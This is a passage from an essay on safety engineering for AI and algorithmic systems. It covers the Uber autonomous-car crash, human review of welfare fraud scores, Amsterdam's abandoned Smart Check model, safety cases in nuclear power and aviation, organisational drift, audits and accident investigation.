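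The sensors on Uber's test car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It also could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally encountered people doing this.

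At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not just make it less severe. The operator was supposed to take over, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

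Her inattention was the probable cause, but NTSB also found that the company had removed or neglected most of the other protection:

- Uber switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. Later tests suggested that the Volvo system would have avoided the crash or made it less severe.
- About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one.
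- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.
- The company had no safety division, and its safety manager had no experience of safety management.

In the military standard's terms, Uber had given up an engineered safeguard and relied on instructions telling the driver to stay alert and not use a phone. After the crash, it changed its radar's frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, a better safeguard that had been feasible all along. Uber also let its own software brake to make a crash less severe, brought back the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

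The board calls this kind of inattention automation complacency, and cites research finding that people are less likely to notice a machine's failures when failures are rare. Improving a model can therefore make a human supervisor worse at noticing the model's remaining failures. Overall safety may still improve, but an office can't treat the model's reliability and the supervisor's attention as independent safeguards.

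### Officials who review scores

An official reviewing a file has hours rather than seconds, so the Tempe crash doesn't prove that review fails in a benefits office. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All rest on the assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively.

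Green finds evidence that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that explanations don't reliably help them. Green also objects that rules requiring human oversight make flawed systems look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to whoever reviewed the case. Dobbe likewise warns that staff may take the blame for failures they have little control over.

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published a study in which 1,345 Dutch civil servants received a prediction that other information called into question. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The civil servants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. They also did not accept advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, although members of the public had done so in an earlier round.

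The experiment weakens the claim that officials are especially inclined to trust algorithms, but it doesn't show that they reliably correct the algorithms' mistakes. The researchers ran it soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which they think had made civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. Officials may also treat a hypothetical case in a survey differently from the fortieth file of a working week. And officials who trust a machine no more than a colleague may still trust both too much.

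The benefits office needs the officials who review its flags to be very reliable. Suppose they review all 670 flags and wrongly confirm those on one in ten of the 490 innocent claimants. The office would then stop payments to 49 honest claimants a year, as many as under the 14-day rule. It could measure the real error rate by including files with known answers among those the officials review. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit their case for using it to public review.

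Lawmakers have mostly kept requiring human review instead of eliminating hazards. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in US federal policy and new state laws.

### Changing the reviewer's job

Leveson holds that operator error is "a product of the environment in which it occurs", so the designer should change the environment rather than remove unreliable operators. Three of her design principles apply to the office.

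**Redundant paths** give the operator more than one way to keep the system safe, so that a single fault can't block them all. If the case system is down the day before payday, an official should still be able to keep a payment going by phoning the finance department, and the claimant should be able to get the same result at the counter.

**Incremental control** lets the operator act in small steps and see the effect of each before taking the next. An official could phone someone, then visit, then ask for one missing document, instead of having to choose between doing nothing and stopping that person's whole income. Uber's software did have an intermediate response, sounding an alert and slowing gradually when hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, but in Tempe this began only about 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber could have designed the car to slow gently as soon as the software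 had trouble identifying what was in the road.

**Error tolerance** means that operators can notice and undo their mistakes before anyone suffers. The office could show officials which of their decisions a court or a colleague later reversed, and wait to stop a claimant's payments until the claimant has confirmed receiving the decision.

These principles make review more useful but slower, and an office that bought the software to save staff time may resist them. Even if the office adopts them, an official who is confidently wrong will not use a second path or take back a decision. A second reviewer helps only if they form a view before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

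### What an explanation can do

Explaining a score seems an obvious way to help officials who can't judge it. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, tested that idea on a model that officials in a major Dutch city once used to detect welfare fraud. They used methods from system safety to identify five types of hazard that the model could have introduced, and asked what explanations could have done about each.

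They conclude that explanation techniques can often address only a small fraction of the hazards of using an algorithm. Several major hazards would have remained even if the city had used a model that people could read directly, because they arise before the model receives its data or after it produces its score. The analysis covers hazards that could have occurred in one city, so it doesn't measure how much harm explanations would have prevented.

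The fictional benefits office has five troubles of its own that make the reasoning concrete:

- **A weekly wage entered as monthly:** an explanation that mentions a suspiciously low income could lead the official straight to the mistake.
- **Inspections concentrated in the south:** the explanation of one score won't reveal this, though an overview of the whole model might show that southern addresses count heavily.
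- **A letter to an old address:** an explanation of the score does not help, because the score is not the problem.
- **A flag that debt collectors take for proof:** an explanation helps only if it travels with the flag and the collectors read it.
- **The 14-day rule:** the payment stops however well anyone understands the score.

Explanations also give claimants something to contest. A claimant who learns that the office suspects them of having an undeclared address can prove otherwise. But this safeguard also depends on people, because the claimant has to receive the explanation, understand it and object in time.

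### Amsterdam decides to stop

Amsterdam tried nearly every remedy in the table's last column before it chose the one at the top. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

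The model was human-readable and used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. According to the city's entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision. The city instructed and trained staff not to trust the model too much.

The first version was still biased. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, gives that version's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

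| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated foreigners worse by the first three measures and Dutch people worse by the last. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It retrained the model with different weights for Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap in that share almost disappeared. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew.

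In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new version. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

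The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the past cases in its training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have easily fixed this. Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the bias had reversed. The journalists and the city noticed the reversal by counting outcomes for each group, and the model's readable design had not prevented it.

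In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Members of the project team had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. In March 2022, before any applicant was exposed to the model, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment was disproportionate. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists greater accuracy than staff as one of its advantages.

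### What remains without the model

Not using a model is the surest way to eliminate the hazards that depend on one, such as a model learning to repeat its own mistakes or giving thousands of people the same wrong score. But the underlying hazard in Amsterdam was that an honest applicant could be investigated without good reason, and caseworkers can cause that too.

When the city tested its existing process, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Investigators found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they examined. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told Guo and Geiger that stopping the pilot was also a decision to return to a biased process. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

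This is a serious objection to treating the old procedure as a safe default, but it isn't a strong argument for Smart Check, which in the pilot was wrong about some of the same groups and led to more people being investigated. An office that rejects a model should analyse the human process as carefully as the model, and it can use many of the same remedies. For example, the rule that no payment stops before an official has established fraud protects a claimant from a caseworker's hunch as well as from a model's score.

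Choosing whom to check at random would eliminate favouritism by both people and models, but it would find little fraud, so the treasury would object with some reason. In the fictional office, 670 random checks would catch about 13 of the 200 fraudsters, compared with the software's 180, and would trouble 657 honest people instead of 490.

People disagree about whether governments should give up such models altogether. Amnesty International opposes using AI for decisions like these. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in machine learning, calls the question difficult. She thinks completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, and suggests that it might be better to keep people from committing fraud in the first place.

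Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, proposed using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone flagged by mistake would then get an unnecessary offer of help rather than an investigation. The city would still need personal data, and this use would not catch fraudsters.

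## Safety cases and the proof that a system is safe enough

Operators rarely eliminate every hazard. A waterworks that lets AI set its chlorine dose could go back to setting it by hand, but people get doses wrong too. Eventually the operator has to persuade somebody else that the system is safe enough. In nuclear power, rail, offshore oil and defence, operators do this with a safety case.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, quotes this standard definition. Engineers begin the case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they scrap the system.

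A hazard analysis produces a list of dangers but doesn't establish whether anybody should switch the system on. An impact assessment records the expected effects, usually for approval inside the same organisation. The author of a safety case has to commit to a claim, support it with an argument and evidence, and get somebody independent to accept it. The methods can work together. For example, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, use STPA to identify hazards that the argument has to address.

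### Who accepts a case

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Operators submit them to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), whose inspectors assess them against published principles. ONR expected to publish revised principles in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The operator must show that it has reduced the risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, it must add a further safeguard unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

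Offshore oil followed after 1988, when explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea led to 167 deaths. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the new rules as a regulator, explains in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that each company chooses its own arguments and then has to defend them to the regulator. On the railways, the European standard EN 50129 requires a safety case, which an independent assessor examines before the safety authority approves the system. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to sign off the safety cases for its own aircraft.

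### A case for a waterworks

In this invented example, a waterworks lets a model set the chlorine dose. The engineers have kept the old controller and added a simple shut-off that closes the outlet if a meter shows too little chlorine.

- **Top claim:** The dosing system does not let undertreated water into the mains while the works draws from its usual river intake, the flow and cloudiness of the water stay within stated limits, and an operator is on duty.
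- **Sub-claim 1:** Whatever dose the model sets, the shut-off closes the outlet before undertreated water gets through. *Evidence:* engineers forced the dose to zero 200 times at different flows, and the outlet closed in time every time. They also checked the wiring and the few lines of logic behind it.
- **Sub-claim 2:** When the river leaves the stated limits, the old controller takes over. *Evidence:* engineers replayed ten years of river records, including 14 floods, and the switch happened each time.
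- **Rebuttal:** The model and the shut-off read the same chlorine meter. If slime coats it and it reads too high, the model will cut the dose and the shut-off will stay open.

The argument links the sub-claims to the top claim. The first sub-claim covers any bad dose within the limits, and the second rules out the model working in conditions where nobody has tested the shut-off. Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation.

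The rebuttal defeats the first sub-claim, although all the evidence for that sub-claim is true. The meter was clean in all 200 tests, so another 200 with a clean meter would not have helped. The engineers could answer the rebuttal by giving the shut-off its own meter, of a different type, and repeating the tests with one of the two meters reading falsely. Safeguards also often create hazards of their own. A town without water has no working fire hydrants, so the engineers would need another claim about what happens when the outlet closes.

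An impact assessment might have recorded "risk of incorrect dosing" and "human oversight in place". Both entries would be true, but a reader could not learn about the shared meter from them. The structure of a safety case gives a critic something specific to challenge.

### Fixing the setting first

The top claim consists mostly of conditions. Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so nobody can test the claim "the car is safe" until it specifies the conditions.

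*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes that developers and auditors of every kind of AI define such a domain before they assess risk. The definition would cover the application, everyone who uses the system or is subject to it, the routes by which data and commands reach it, the legally protected groups it may affect, and the assets at stake.

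Part of the argument is about words. AI developers often equate safety with alignment, meaning that a system follows human goals and values. Khlaaf objects that doing what people want is an ordinary system requirement, and that safety engineers also ask what harm a system can cause while meeting its requirements, as Robodebt did. AI developers also borrowed the term "red teaming" from computer security, where it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. They use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers. A minister who hears that experts have red-teamed a chatbot could wrongly conclude that somebody tested the department's defences.

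Khlaaf is right that such confusion can create false confidence, but a system's domain can be hard to define. A waterworks can define it by the flow and cloudiness of its water, which it can measure. A benefits office might limit its fraud score to "claimants with ordinary employment", but officials would disagree about who belongs in that group, and new kinds of work keep appearing.

General-purpose models, such as large language models, make the problem worse because their developers don't know whether a customer will use them to draft letters or to advise on chlorine. Khlaaf therefore calls for a separate assessment of each intended use, and compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design rather than vehicles in general. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) similarly notes that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines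 and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

A developer could try to write a safety case that covers every use of a language model. McDermid and colleagues describe how hard this was for an electric motor for cars, which is much simpler and has far fewer uses. One manufacturer might fit a motor to each wheel while another fits a single motor to the rear axle, and a failure has different effects in each car. Covering all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design.

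So the waterworks has to write the safety case for its own use, even though the developer holds much of the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would help the people who build applications with it. One such claim might be about how often the model misreads a table of numbers.

### Guarding the model or vouching for it

The waterworks case contains no claim that the model is accurate. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) favours designs of this kind, which rely on the AI part as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts, called guards, that engineers can check by conventional means. The paper contrasts this with the "trustworthiness perspective", in which developers seek confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby's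 other paper compares reliance on model adjustments with "the fox guarding the henhouse".

Their main reason is that testing supports much less confidence than people expect. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. Six weeks of faultless dosing would therefore give only about a 50% chance of another six. Aircraft makers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 115,000 years.

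Engineers get round this by studying how the system works. If the design makes them 95% confident that the system contains no faults, a trial without failures makes it likely that the system will run for another ten times as long without one. A six-week trial would then support a claim about more than a year of operation. An engineer can have this confidence before testing a shut-off with one meter and one valve, but Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can understand a learned model well enough to have it.

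The approach works well when a guard can measure the danger directly. But a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other road users, which itself requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and describe a spectrum between the two perspectives, with layers of guards in which only the innermost has to be simple. The benefits office poses a different problem, because no simple guard can check whether an official's finding of fraud is true.

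The University of York has developed a method called AMLAS for systems that have to rely on a machine learning model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines reusable patterns for the safety argument with a process that produces the evidence while developers build the model. The process has six stages: defining the model's role in the larger system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, checking the result and putting it into use.

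*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking system, which must recognise pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process. For the waterworks, one of these might be a record showing that the training data include enough days of flood water.

AMLAS gives engineers a disciplined way to claim some credit for the model, but they have to get the requirements right first. If the waterworks asks only for a low average error in the dose, the developers could produce excellent evidence that a model meets the requirement even though it fails after every heavy storm. Bloomfield and Rushby, like Leveson, blame flawed requirements for accidents. They report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. AMLAS starts from the larger system for this reason, but following it won't reveal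 a hazard that the system's engineers have missed.

### What nuclear regulators have tried

The best-documented recent trial took place in Britain. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project, completed in March 2026, in which regulators, nuclear companies and AI experts worked through two possible uses of AI: finding defects in X-ray images of welds, and sorting nuclear waste, for example by separating intermediate-level from low-level items.

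The participants wrote fragments of mock safety cases under three claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system initially meets them, and that it will continue to meet them. They asked what evidence each claim needed and whether anyone was likely to have it. They studied AMLAS as an example, but York, which developed AMLAS, was a partner in the project, so this is not an independent endorsement.

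Nuclear manufacturers make few defective welds, so a developer has few examples for training a model. ONR suggests considering data from other industries or artificial images, but the developer would then have to show in the safety case that these resemble real defects. The narrowness of the task helped, because a person can check whether a model has found a crack in an image far more easily than whether a general-purpose model is right about many different things.

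ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it did not approve them. Their safety will depend on the detailed design, and a separate team will judge any real application. That separation matters because the project's stated aim was to speed up the use of AI, and a regulator that helps a company draft its arguments may find it harder to reject them later. ONR (2026) plans to train more inspectors and review the project after a year.

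The report also supports both Dobbe's claim and Bloomfield and Rushby's approach. It mentions a possible "lack of recognised consensus" on how to assure AI, and summarises a study that ONR commissioned. The study found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, but concluded that operators could use AI in many applications if they combined it with other technology.

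Participants in an international project also developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). Britain's rail regulator, ORR, was at an earlier stage. In 2026 it promised to clarify its expectations for AI by the end of September, according to its *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI*. The nuclear trials show that engineers can state an argument for an AI tool in the usual form, but not that the form catches mistakes, because nobody had to make a decision about a real system.

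### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called the case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

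*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case was produced. The ministry left the whole case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. About 40% of the risks were still open or badly handled, including the fatal one. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel could meet a very hot pipe. It got its final signatures during a slide presentation.

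Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and warns that whoever writes one is prone to this bias. An engineer asked to show that the dosing system is safe will think of testing the shut-off, but has less reason to consider slime on the meter.

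At a 2020 workshop, Leveson said that trying to prove a system safe through hazard analysis is futile, according to Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020). She wants engineers to use the analysis to design safety in from the start. York engineers reply that the safety case need not wait until the design is complete. But they accept the danger of bias, and *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to avoid.

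### Doubt and challenge

The Haddon-Cave review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. It recommended keeping safety cases, but making them short and writing them in-house with the help of front-line staff. It also recommended calling them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2014), the regulator it set up in 2010.

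Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the method requires the people writing a safety case to search for reasons why each claim might be false and to record how they answered them. A critic can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. At the waterworks, a critic looking for ways the town's water could be poisoned would probably examine the meter early.

Wilkinson relies more on the regulator. Offshore regulators in Britain and Australia challenge safety cases rigorously because they know that companies are biased, and Wilkinson thinks Leveson pays too little attention to this. Leveson (2014) answered a similar point on a mailing list for safety engineers, writing that review will not solve the problem if the methods of analysis are inadequate.

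Each seems right about a different kind of claim. A competent outsider could have seen that the Nimrod had fuel lines near a very hot pipe and nothing to put out a fire. But an outsider has no reliable way to check a claim that a learned model will recognise every kind of flood water. Independent challenge is therefore more useful where the argument rests on guards and rules than where it rests on the model.

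Challenge can also fail in practice. After the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground. In nuclear power, a government taskforce found in 2025 that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, and that regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. ONR acknowledges this in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Companies that fear their safety case will be rejected have a reason to make it longer.

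There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that the North Sea figures don't support her claim. A 2003 review of the British experience found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, partly because some had never examined their operations so systematically. But major accidents are rare and have many causes, so neither side can isolate the effect of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend the method, also regard its effectiveness as a largely open question.

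### What a welfare office would need

A benefits office could already write a safety case, but nobody would be responsible for deciding whether to reject it. In September 2026 the British government published a toolkit to help public bodies manage the risks of AI, which it sorts into nine categories, according to the law firm TLT (2026). The toolkit is guidance, so an office that follows it still judges its own work.

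The lack of a regulator matters as soon as the fictional office chooses the top claim of its safety case. The office could claim that the software wrongly flags no more than 5% of honest claims. This is true, and the office could support it with excellent evidence while still wrongly stopping 49 benefits a year. If it instead claimed that no honest claimant loses a payment before somebody has established fraud, the 14-day rule would prove it wrong. The office will prefer the claim it can prove, so a reviewer needs the power to reject the top claim as well as the evidence, and to keep the system switched off until the office has a better claim.

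Somebody also has to decide what "safe enough" means. The nuclear test would be fairly demanding here. If one in ten of the 670 people the software flags each year doesn't answer the letter, the office could phone all 67. On the earlier estimate, these calls would keep about 15 honest claimants from losing their payments. No office could plausibly call the cost of the calls grossly disproportionate. But parliament would have to write such a test into benefit law, because it weighs claimants' losses against public money.

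An audit office, an ombudsman or a data protection authority could act as the reviewer if it had the legal power and the staff. Staffing may be harder, since ONR says that the skills to judge AI from suppliers are limited even in the nuclear sector. The public body buying the system would also need a contract that lets it and the reviewer see the supplier's evidence. ONR expects intellectual property disputes over this access. It also insists that a nuclear operator stays legally accountable whatever it buys, and the same should apply to a municipality.

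Claimants and front-line officials should be able to submit rebuttals, much as Haddon-Cave wanted aircrews and mechanics to help write the cases for their aircraft. They can do this only if they can read the case. The office may have good reason to keep some fraud indicators secret, but not the 14-day rule or its count of wrongly stopped payments.

Few municipalities could afford to write a complete safety case of their own. A ministry could write the parts that are the same everywhere, such as the argument about the benefit law. It would have to leave the local parts to each office, because only the people who open the post there know, for example, what happens to a returned letter.

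## Finding hazards that appear after deployment

A safety case describes an office as it was when somebody accepted the case. Two years later, the vendor may have replaced the model, a new manager may have cut the time allowed for each file, and the clerk who knew what to do with returned letters may have retired. Dobbe, following Leveson, wants feedback during operation both to correct mistakes in the original hazard analysis and to detect unsafe changes before they lead to a loss. Detecting unsafe changes is harder, because each change usually looks reasonable to whoever makes it.

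### Why systems drift

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the standard account of such changes in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which describes work as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation runs out of money; beyond the second, staff have more work than they will accept; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push away from the first boundary by demanding savings, and staff move away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements lead towards the third boundary, and people rarely know how close it is.

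Extra safeguards can hide a gradual movement toward unsafe operation. If one lapses, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody notices. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Different people had added equipment, accepted excess passengers and cargo, moved the ship to a port with a different type of berth, and pressed the crew for time. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined.

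The benefits office could drift in the same way, even after adopting the rule that no payment stops until an official has established fraud. At first, officials spend three hours on each of the 670 flagged files. They must write a justification to clear a claimant but can confirm a flag with one click. After a budget cut, they start to confirm doubtful cases because the claimant can appeal. The appeals staff assume an official has examined the evidence, so they check only the procedure. If officials used to confirm one in ten flags on innocent claimants and now confirm three in ten, the office stops 147 innocent claimants' payments a year instead of 49, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

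A vendor can bring the office closer to the boundary. Suppose other customers want to catch more fraud, so the vendor lowers the threshold for everyone and the office receives 1,000 flags a year. With the same staff, officials now have two hours per file. The review is weaker, even though the vendor did what its customers wanted and the office kept to its budget. Kroll and colleagues mention a more dramatic case, in which a faulty update to a popular security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Everyone noticed that failure at once, but an office might not notice for months that a model had begun to flag different people.

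Rasmussen's theory of drift is most useful for predicting that people will skip the checks that take effort and whose absence has no visible effect. It doesn't predict when an accident will follow. The evidence for the theory is also limited. Rasmussen drew on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, and those reports can't show how many organisations faced the same pressures and stayed safe. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a computer simulation, reproduces the drift, but it starts from Rasmussen's own concepts, so it shows that the theory is consistent but not that offices behave this way.

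Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies, wider safety margins and campaigns for a "safety culture". People tend to use up a wider margin. For example, an official might read a file less carefully once a second official reads it too. The campaigns work only as long as managers keep up the pressure. He prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it.

### Early warnings

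To see the boundary, an office has to measure something that changes before many people lose money. The benefits office could track these figures:

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that officials reject | It falls well below 73% | Officials have stopped questioning the scores |
| Time spent on a file | The typical time falls from three hours to one | Budget cuts or too many flags |
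| Time until somebody opens a returned letter | It rises from one week to three | The post room is short of staff |
| Scores of 1,000 stored claims after each update | The model flags different people | The vendor has changed the model |
| Stopped payments that the office later restores | The number rises | Officials are making more wrong decisions |

Careful officials should reject all 490 flags on innocent people, which are about 73% of all flags. If they reject only half of all flags, or 335, they must have confirmed at least 155 flags on innocent people. The office needs random checks to make sure that the share of flags on innocent people is still about 73%.

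Running an updated model on the 1,000 stored claims can show changes that don't appear in the totals. The model might flag 67 claims, as before, but 30 of them might belong to different people. The number of restored payments is a late signal, because somebody has already gone without money. It is also ambiguous, since it may fall because decisions have improved or because claimants have given up appealing.

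Small offices also need more time to tell whether flags have really increased. This one receives about 13 a week, and a 30% rise to 17 could easily be chance. Over a quarter, the same rise would bring about 218 flags instead of 168, which is hard to explain by chance.

Someone then has to act on the figures. Kroll and colleagues observe that letting staff raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. The office could decide in advance to switch off the flags if officials reject fewer than 60% of them in a quarter. Otherwise, the head will have to decide in a busy month and will be tempted to wait for the next quarter's figures.

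### Audits, and who may look at what

Auditors check whether people still respect the constraints in practice, and what they can find depends on what they are allowed to see. For AI in the European Union, the access rules come partly from the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). De Troya and colleagues describe the position of Dutch ombudsmen and civil society groups.

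| Who | What they may examine |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office | Premises, records, data and the AI system itself, mainly where one company or group supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it |
| National market surveillance authorities | The documentation and training data of other high-risk systems, and how bodies such as municipalities use them |
| Authorities that protect fundamental rights | Documents created under the AI Act, which they request through the market surveillance authority |
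| Municipal ombudsmen in the Netherlands | The municipality's conduct; it has to cooperate with their investigations |
| Civil society groups | The public register, and whatever they obtain through freedom of information requests or the courts |

If a municipality buys a chatbot from the company that developed the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the company and a national authority supervises the municipality. The two supervisors have to share what they know to see the whole system. Much of the documentation is also not required until December 2027.

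Dobbe writes that audits can fail because people behave differently when they expect one and because the auditor may not be independent. Leveson's answer is a participatory audit, which carries no punishment and covers every layer of the control structure, including the people affected. In the benefits office, the auditors would examine the budget cut and the ministry's targets as well as the officials' files. An audit without punishment may get more honest answers, but it gives a reluctant manager less reason to change anything. GAO's recommendation on US risk assessments, for example, was still open more than a year later.

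### Investigating accidents

In May 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The NTSB, the US transport accident board, agreed that both drivers had made mistakes. But as Dobbe recounts, it also found that the car's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system was not designed to recognise a crossing lorry.

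Safety researchers call the temptation to stop at the first satisfying explanation "root cause seduction". Rasmussen gives two reasons to resist it. First, if an organisation has drifted to the boundary of safe operation, another trigger will set off the accident later even if the first is removed. Second, investigators can nearly always find someone who broke a rule, because nobody follows rules to the letter in normal work. Following every rule disrupts work so much that civil servants can use it as a form of strike.

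Rasmussen and Inge Svedung instead map the decisions at each level that made an accident possible. In one of their cases, an oil lorry left the road and its tank leaked into a drinking water reservoir. The map starts with the snow, the narrow road and the driver's speed. It continues upwards through the delivery schedule, the design of the tank and the road maintenance budget to national transport policy.

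Such a map can include so many causes that nobody feels responsible for any of them. Sometimes a single repair is enough, and on the Boeing 737 MAX it would have been enough to compare the two sensors. A sensible investigator looks for the quick repair and also asks why the organisation hadn't already made it.

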